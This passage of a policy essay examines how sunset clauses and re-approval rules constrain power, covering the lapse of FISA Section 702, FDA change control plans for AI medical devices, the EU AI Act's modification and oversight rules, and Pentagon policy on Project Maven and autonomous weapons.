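Under the original act of 1978, the government has to convince a court that each person it wants to monitor is probably a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 removes that step for foreigners outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. They submit these as a *certification* to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves and order American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

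The agencies may not target Americans (here including permanent residents). But when an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the stored messages for the American's name without a warrant. Data gathered to watch foreigners can thus be used to investigate someone at home. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains the constitutional objection that searching the stored data may count as a separate search that needs its own warrant. A federal trial court in New York has accepted that argument, and the surveillance court has rejected it. Officials reply that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they have the evidence a judge would need to issue a warrant.

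### What Congress did at each deadline

Section 702 grew out of a programme that the Bush administration began after the attacks of September 2001, when it collected communications on its own authority, without the court. After the press exposed the programme in 2005, the administration sought the court's approval. In May 2007 the court insisted on approving each target. Congress responded with a temporary law that let the government skip that step, and Section 702 replaced that law in 2008, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts.

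| Decision | Next end date | Effect on the powers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007, temporary law | February 2008 | Widened |
| July 2008, Section 702 | End of 2012 | Main power kept, with fuller court review |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Left alone |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Narrowed slightly, with new rules on searches |
| December 2023, in the annual defense bill | 19 April 2024 | Left alone |
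| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Widened and narrowed |
| April 2026, two extensions | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | Left alone |

The 2018 rules on searches did not constrain the FBI much. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, quotes the surveillance court, which found in 2022 that the bureau's compliance problems were "persistent and widespread". In March of that year the government reported that more than 278,000 searches of FISA data had broken the rules.

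The 2024 renewal therefore tightened those rules. FBI staff now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American, and must write down the factual basis for the search. They may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except in some cases, such as threats to life. Searches for politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval. Congress also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But an amendment requiring a warrant to search for an American failed narrowly in the House.

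The same law also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which the government may gather intelligence, and let agencies use the data to vet every foreigner travelling to the United States. Its most disputed change expanded the range of companies that must cooperate. The government had tried to compel an unnamed provider, and two courts had ruled that the provider's service fell outside the existing law. Rather than add only that type of service, Congress covered almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the intelligence committee, promised to narrow the wording in a later bill, but negotiators removed the correction from that year's final defense bill, according to Brookings.

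A renewal gives both supporters and critics of a power a chance to change it. The old list of companies had held up in court when judges refused a government request, but the approaching deadline led to a bill in which Congress could rewrite the list. The fix was left to another bill that could pass without it.

Still, the 2024 safeguards seem to have helped. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. Brookings cites a 2025 court opinion and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, both of which attributed better compliance partly to the new rules.

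### The lapse of June 2026

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* notes that the 2024 law ran for only two years, the shortest term of any full renewal so far. In April 2026, House Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules defeated a five-year extension and then an 18-month one. On 17 April, Congress settled for an extension to the end of the month, after what PBS NewsHour's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) describes as a chaotic scramble past midnight.

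The House then passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, including prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse. The bill had no chance in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Hours before the deadline, Congress instead extended the power until 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

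Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, could have delayed that extension. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he let it through after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee promised to ask for the release of a surveillance court opinion dated 17 March. In their letter, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), they said they expected publication within 15 days, so that senators could read the opinion before voting on a longer renewal. The government did not publish it in time. In September it also missed a statutory deadline, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

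By early June, a three-year compromise without a warrant requirement looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte had the job. Warner voted against the Senate's long-term bill, which he had helped draft, and seven Republicans also voted to block it because they wanted stronger reforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, to 2 July, by 218 votes to 198. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) attributes the defeat mainly to the dispute over Pulte. Section 702 expired the next day.

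Most members of Congress on both sides wanted some version of Section 702. Its renewal failed because of a worry about who would control the power, not because Congress weighed the evidence and decided against it. That worry could stop the renewal only because the power had an end date.

### Why collection continued

The law that created Section 702 contains a *saving clause*, a provision that keeps some existing authority in force after the rest expires. Under it, any order or authorisation already in effect continues until its own end date. The surveillance court approved a new one-year certification on 17 March 2026, about a month before the first of that spring's deadlines. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), collection could therefore continue for nine months after the lapse.

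Some legislators doubted that companies would go along with this. According to The Washington Times (2026), Warner said providers had told Congress in 2024 that a certification alone would not be enough, because they needed legal protection from customer lawsuits. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said nobody had tested the theory in court.

The legal evidence favours the Brennan Center. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under the temporary law of 2007, which had by then expired. The surveillance court held that the order was still valid under a similar saving clause. The current clause is stronger because it expressly keeps companies' protection from liability in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A company that refuses also risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell,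 a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could have avoided.

On 6 June, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to look for other ways of monitoring the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising the surveillance. Such an order would have weakened the statutory end date far more than the saving clause did, because Congress would have set no end date for the order.

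The debate lost urgency once the deadline had passed without visible harm. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found legislators busy with other matters a month later. Trump had meanwhile said he would approve a renewal only together with an unrelated voter identification bill.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses, starting in the new year. Himes, who was in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wanted to renew Section 702 before then, arguing that the next Congress would pass a "very different" version. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

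Wyden opposed adding Section 702 to the bill unless the bill contained major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never felt so close. More than 25 civil society groups also objected to adding the power during the final negotiations, when few members could debate or amend it. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives. In mid-November the negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702, and Congress had not restored it by 4 December.

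The end date will have its intended effect only if nothing passes before 17 March 2027. The government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person is a foreign power or its agent. There are almost 350,000 targets, and many would not meet that test.

### Section 215: a lapse that lasted

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and intelligence investigations. The National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice that became public in 2013. In 2015 the section lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it with new limits, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the agencies reported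 no disruption from the lapse.

Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020, along with two wiretap powers. The Senate voted the next day to extend all three for 77 days, but the extension never became law (Congressional Record, 2020). A saving clause again kept the powers available for investigations that had begun before the expiry date and for new investigations into earlier events. The surveillance expert Julian Sanchez told The New York Times that a gap of several weeks might therefore make little difference to the FBI.

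The lapse did make a difference over a longer period. In a later letter, the Department of Justice said that the FBI had not used the expired powers in foreign intelligence investigations begun after 15 March 2020. It also said that the FBI had not used the president's own authority to collect the same material, and had relied on the saving clause in "a limited number" of older cases. Outsiders have little means of checking this account. If it is accurate, the lapse took the powers away from every new investigation, and the exception shrank as old investigations closed.

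The Section 702 clause works differently because it preserves a whole programme for a fixed period and depends on a date that the government can influence. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) reports that the court approved a new certification on 5 April 2024, two weeks before that year's deadline. By obtaining a certification shortly before each deadline, the government can keep the programme running for almost a year after the end date in the statute.

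### Sunset reviews outside surveillance

American states have used sunset clauses on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states had one by the early 1980s. Under these laws, an agency ceases to exist on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. The reviews took a lot of work and mostly led to the closure of minor bodies, and several states later repealed or suspended them.

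Texas kept its sunset system, which dates from 1977 and covers about 130 agencies, most of them on a 12-year cycle. An agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a separate commission then investigate it, hold hearings and recommend whether to keep it, and the legislature decides. In more than four decades, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred the work of roughly 50 more. That is a real effect, but far more reviews have ended with the agency continuing under amended rules. The number of abolitions is therefore a poor measure of the system's value. Amendments are easy to count but harder to attribute to the system, because a legislature can amend an agency's rules without any deadline.

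Politicians have also used the Texas system as leverage for unrelated goals. In 2017 legislators let a routine bill fail that would have extended the life of five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, although nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing them. The lieutenant governor wanted a special session on other matters, including a bill about which toilets transgender people could use, and the threat to the agencies forced the governor to call one. The legislature then saved all five agencies.

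Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are better than permanent ones. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they let a legislature act on a newly recognised risk and decide again once it knows more. Rebecca Kysar, studying tax law in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), warned that interest groups that benefit from an expiring provision have to keep lobbying for it, and that politicians can profit from their dependence. Both effects are plausible in surveillance law, although the main party asking for renewal there is the government.

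Abroad, some temporary counterterrorism powers have become permanent and others have lapsed. Britain passed a temporary terrorism act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, then made many of its powers permanent in 2000. Canada set a five-year limit on two of its post-2001 powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. The government asked for an extension in 2007, and the House of Commons refused by 159 votes to 124. The government's lack of a majority probably mattered more than the wording of the clause. The powers lapsed, and parliament restored them only in 2013.

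### What the wording of an end date can change

| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702: end dates up to 30 April 2026 | Congress | The power ended once existing certifications ran out | Partly, because the laws are public but the court's orders are secret at first | Possible loss of intelligence | Openly lifted |
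| Section 702: end date of 12 June 2026 | Congress | As above | Partly, as above | As above | Refused-and-held against renewal, but emptied as a limit on collection until March 2027 |
| Section 702: list of companies before 2024 | Congress | It stayed | Barely, through heavily redacted rulings | Loss of one provider's data | Refused-and-held in court, then openly lifted |
| Section 702: FBI search rules before 2024 | Congress, with the court approving detailed procedures | They stayed | Only later, through published rulings and reports | Slower investigations | Emptied |
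| Section 215: end date of 15 March 2020 | Congress | The power ended for most new investigations | Barely, because the public depends on the department's account | Loss of a way to get records | Refused-and-held for new investigations |

In defence of sunset clauses, Brookings argues that a looming renewal makes Congress examine the programme in public and gives the agencies a reason to obey the rules. The fall in FBI searches fits that argument, and most of Section 702's reforms have come through renewals. The Brennan Center objects that congressional leaders repeatedly used the deadline to push bills that nobody could amend, warning that surveillance would "go dark" otherwise. Both are right, because the deadline puts pressure on the agencies in the years before it, when they want a good record to show, and on legislators in the final weeks.

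A *saving clause* can relieve that late pressure by assuring legislators that surveillance won't halt abruptly. In 2026 it relieved too much of the pressure, and Congress did nothing for months. A shorter clause, allowing perhaps 60 or 90 days to wind down, would protect current operations while still pressing Congress to act by the deadline. Or the law could bar any new certification from outlasting the statute. The Section 215 version, which limits the exception to older cases, suits a power that agencies use case by case, but it would be hard to apply to continuous mass collection.

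*Short extensions* are harder to judge. The two in April 2026 changed nothing in the law and produced no new public evidence, but they preserved the critics' bargaining power, which a five-year renewal would have removed. An extension would be more useful if it set a condition for the next renewal. Wyden obtained only a letter asking for the court opinion. If the extension law had made any further renewal conditional on the opinion's publication, the government would have had a reason to publish it.

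Attaching the renewal of a surveillance power to a must-pass bill hides the decision, because members who object to the power have to vote against the whole bill. Congress extended Section 702 past its deadline this way in December 2023, by putting the extension in the defense bill. A legislature could require a separate vote on every renewal, but in the US an ordinary law requiring this would not bind a later Congress.

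Who must produce the evidence also matters. The best-known figure in the debate, that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, comes from the government. It shows that the programme is useful, but not how much a warrant rule would reduce that usefulness, because the rule would apply only to searches for Americans. The 2024 law did better by requiring the inspector general to report on the FBI's searches within 545 days, about six months before the next deadline. That gave Congress an assessment by someone other than the programme's users, and time to read it.

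An end date can remove safeguards along with powers. The June 2026 repeal covered the whole part of FISA that contains Section 702, including the sections that govern surveillance of Americans abroad. The 2024 law also required the FBI to audit every search for an American, but only for two years or until the attorney general certified that the bureau had its own auditing process. Safeguards should continue until somebody votes to end them, even when the powers in the same law have an end date.

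## Rules that require a new approval when a system changes

Unlike a sunset clause, a rule that requires new approval after a change works only if somebody recognises the change as significant, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS. Two legal schemes make significant changes easier to recognise by tying approval to a written statement of the system's purpose. The US scheme for medical software is in use, while the main duties under the European Union's AI Act do not yet apply.

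### How US approval ties a device to its purpose

To sell diagnostic software in the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a stated *intended use*. Under the common 510(k) route, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It must usually apply again if a later change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers of AI software, who improve their products by retraining them on new data.

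A company can describe future changes to a device in its application, in a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company does not have to apply again if it later makes those changes in the agreed way. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

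The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers the source of new data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will learn about the update. Test data must stay separate from training data. If a change fails its tests and the company can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and drop the change.

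The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

A plan can allow retraining to improve accuracy, changes to make the device work with new scanners, or tuning for a subgroup of the patients already covered. It can't take the device outside its intended use, and the company usually needs a new authorisation to change the plan. The guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

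### From ordering the queue to ruling out disease

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the company retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and make it work with more X-ray machines. If the company then uses the same images to train it to spot collapsed lungs, with equal accuracy, the company must submit a new application because the plan did not include that change.

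Suppose the company next wants the program to clear normal images without a radiologist reading them. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show a misplaced tube, and the program catches 95 of those. When the program only orders the queue, the other five patients wait longer, but a radiologist still reads their images. Under the new use, nobody would read them. The program's accuracy is the same in both cases, and the model may be identical. The intended-use rule would still require a new approval, while a rule based only on changed code or worse test results would not.

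Hospitals have good reasons to want this step. According to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, the FDA authorised the first queue-ordering device in 2018, for suspected strokes. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. It also notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* adds that reading mostly normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss something. Letting software clear normal images might therefore be safer overall, and the rule allows it if the company shows good evidence for that use.

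A hospital could also gradually reach the same result without the company's involvement. If low-priority images nearly always turn out to be normal, radiologists may start to skim them. The software and its stated purpose would stay the same, so the company would have nothing to submit. No study seems to have measured how often hospitals use AI devices outside their cleared purpose.

### What the US record shows

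Plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised that year, and 28 of them, or about 17%, had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024.

The FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters more for authority creep because, like the refund reviewer's cumulative rule, it stops small losses from adding up.

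*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy, but for subgroups of patients the protocol required a comparison with the previous version. If the company repeated that comparison over many updates, results for one subgroup could slip a little each time while overall accuracy stayed on target.

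There is no public record of the FDA taking action against a company for departing from a plan. This is weak evidence that companies comply, since they keep the test records in their own files. The FDA also doesn't intend to re-review changes that followed a plan, although it expects a summary of them in the company's next application.

AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports a more direct challenge to the requirement to apply at all, a request to exempt diagnostic radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition argued that the process was burdensome and badly suited to fast-changing AI, and that manufacturers often offered a narrower product in the US as a result. The FDA rejected these arguments, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that a wrong result may not be apparent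 before it harms a patient. With a suspicious screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. This reasoning applies even more strongly to software that clears images no person will read.

A new review also protects patients only as well as its evidence allows. The count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators rarely see evidence about patient outcomes. A company can show that a new version is as accurate as the old one without showing that either helps patients.

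### Purpose and modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for its *intended purpose* before putting it on the market.

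Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications, which is much like how a US change control plan works.

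The Act also covers changes made by someone other than the provider. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, takes on the provider's duties. For example, a company that uses another company's general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed, even though the chatbot's model hasn't changed. The FDA's plans, by contrast, bind only the manufacturer.

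The chatbot's original provider has to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, such an exclusion fails if the provider's marketing promotes those uses anyway, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

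Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

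These duties don't generally require a person to approve each decision, and they can't guarantee that a reviewer pays attention. An employer could appoint a qualified reviewer and then send them 500 recommendations a day. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risk. Under such guidance, an employer that cut its reviewers from ten to one might have to consider whether it needed a new assessment.

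### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight and the rule on who becomes a provider. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have started.

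| Duties under the AI Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | In force, since 2 December for systems released before August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
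| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late, and that complying without them would have cost companies much more. Those reasons are fair, but public bodies had caused part of the problem. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines on high-risk systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

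The delay also gives companies 16 more months to release systems for the listed uses before the rules begin. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. This gives companies a reason to keep later changes small, or to describe them as small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

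### Many changes below the threshold

Schnurr describes a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer could start using the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. The vendor could replace the underlying model. In each case it is unclear whether the change is substantial. If all these changes happened over two years, the retailer would be using a different model with different weights to judge different applicants, possibly without a new assessment.

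The total effect is even harder to see when several organisations make the changes. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from four vendors. Following a plan agreed in advance, one vendor updates a program that scores patients' risk before surgery, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But another vendor's program uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms, and nobody has tested that program with the new scores. Its warnings could get worse even though nobody has changed it. Separate decisions combined in a similar way in the ferry disaster that Rasmussen studied.

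General-purpose assistants have no original assessment to measure changes against. Personnel staff may start by asking one to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to use AI for hiring. An AI agent could also enter a high-risk area by itself while working on a broader task. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes suits such agents poorly, because it assumes someone deliberately chose the new purpose.

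Defenders of plans agreed in advance can argue that such plans solve much of this problem. The regulator sees all the planned changes at the start, instead of one request at a time, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also recommends testing planned changes in combination as well as individually. This argument is strong for a single device with a narrow plan and tests that use the original version as the baseline.

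The requirement for a new approval is weaker for devices without a plan for future changes, which included most AI devices authorised in 2024. For these devices, the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant enough to report. In Europe, providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, and one that anticipates almost every change would leave little to trigger a second. The baseline can also move, because a version that the FDA clears in a later application can become the basis for comparison with new products. Regulators need to be able to update the baseline, but each update can hide how far a product has moved from the original.

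Schnurr proposes a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but wants routine updates to remain exempt and warns that the check would raise companies' costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, so the paper's concern about costs is unsurprising. The check would still be worth having, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a particular change went too far. To work, it would have to compare the system with the version originally assessed and examine both its code and how people now use it.

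| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 510(k) review of radiology AI | Congress, or the FDA by exemption | Review stayed compulsory | Partly, because clearances are public | Delay and narrower products | Refused-and-held against the petition |
| US: bounds of a change control plan | The FDA, at the company's request | The bounds stayed | Barely, because companies keep the test records | Delay to changes outside the plan | Never tested |
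| EU: original start date for high-risk duties | Parliament and Council | The duties would have begun | Yes, in the published law | Compliance without finished standards | Openly lifted |
| EU: new assessment after a substantial modification | Parliament and Council | The rule will take effect on the new dates | Partly, through a public register of systems | Repeated assessments | Never tested |
| EU: human oversight duty | Parliament and Council | As above | Barely, because reviewers work inside the organisation | Staff time and slower decisions | Never tested |

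## Military AI: from labelling drone video to limits on weapons

A company needs a new approval from the FDA before its X-ray software can clear images without a doctor reading them. The Pentagon has a similar rule for weapons that choose their own targets, but the rule does not require a new review for software that only suggests targets to a person. Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, began by labelling objects in drone video and now helps commanders decide what to strike.

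### From drone video to targets

Deputy defense secretary Bob Work created Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones in the campaign against Islamic State were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first job was to supply software for "object detection, classification, and alerts", the memo said, as quoted by GovConWire. According to the Department of Defense, the software would initially look for 38 classes of objects. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work unleashes AI on intel data* (2017) said this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button".

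That was a fair description of the remit. If the software mislabelled a lorry, an analyst might waste time on the wrong piece of film. But the project was always meant to reduce human involvement in video analysis. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* describes that goal, along with producing more intelligence that commanders could act on.

| Date | What Maven did | Users | Reason given |
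|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Labelled objects in drone video | Intelligence analysts | Too much video for people to watch |
| February 2024 | Helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria | US Central Command | A faster pace of operations after October 2023 |
| March 2026 | Combined data on a digital map and helped identify targets | Every combatant command | Linking sensors and weapons across the forces |
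| From March 2026 | Began moving to permanent funding | The whole department | Stable money for development and integration |

The 2024 entry comes from an interview that Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, gave to Bloomberg. Moore said the software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes on a single day, and that a person checked every step that involved AI.

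By 2026 the programme's main product was the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data-analytics firm Palantir. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it was used in every regional theatre. On 9 March 2026, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a *program of record*, a programme with an established place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg wrote that this would give commanders the command and control they needed "to fight and win wars" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department had until the end of September to complete the change, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

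Each extension had a sensible reason, usually the same one as in 2017: the military had more information than its staff could handle in time. The last step gave the system no new power over targets, but it made continuing the default. An experimental project can end when its money runs out, while somebody has to decide to cancel an established programme.

### What a person must still decide

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the military keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

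The more exact statement is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It separates two kinds of weapon by who selects the target:

- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- A *semi-autonomous* one is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

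A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a given model. Within those bounds, the operator only has to select the targets. A semi-autonomous system may find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator selects and time the shot.

The definition does not specify how much thought a selection requires. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day, and officers reject 20 a day in the first month and one a day in the twelfth. The software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Either way, the system counts as semi-autonomous, because an operator still selects each target. Commanders could tell the difference by mixing in proposals they know to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch, but the directive does not require such a test.

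It does not set a minimum time for a decision either. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand and training that lets them use "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. NOTUS cites a report that Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, since planners can prepare targets well in advance and many teams work at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per attack. The Pentagon's statement to NOTUS did not include the number of people involved or the time they had.

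A lack of time to check targets may not have been the main problem. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. It is unclear whether AI contributed. But an officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record will approve it no matter how long the check takes.

### Directive 3000.09: a rule the Pentagon can rewrite

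The directive requires two rounds of senior review for most autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and three senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. Reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that tests were realistic and that lawyers have reviewed it.

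Exemptions from this review include all semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences, such as a ship's guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

It also requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. That approval is a better baseline than the one Boeing used for MCAS. But the service that owns the weapon generally has to notice the difference, and the working group that can advise on whether a review is needed does so on request.

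The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but only at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The exception is understandable for a military, but the pressure to skip the review will also be greatest during a war.

The Pentagon revised its 2012 directive in January 2023, lengthening it from 15 pages to 24 and adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and the working group. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits, and an official told the outlet that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

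Lawfare links the update to the end of the directive's ten-year term. Under a general Pentagon rule from 2012, set out in the Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, a directive expires after ten years unless somebody reissues it or certifies that it is current. Unlike the end dates in French and US surveillance law, expiry here would have removed a limit on a power.

The old version may have constrained people more than its wording justified. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel, responsible for counter-drone technology, who believed the policy forbade uses it expressly exempted. This is rare evidence of a limit that stopped someone without a formal refusal, though it stopped something the policy did not restrict. The clearer 2023 text was partly meant to end such misunderstandings.

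Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon did not answer such questions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as still "largely unforthcoming".

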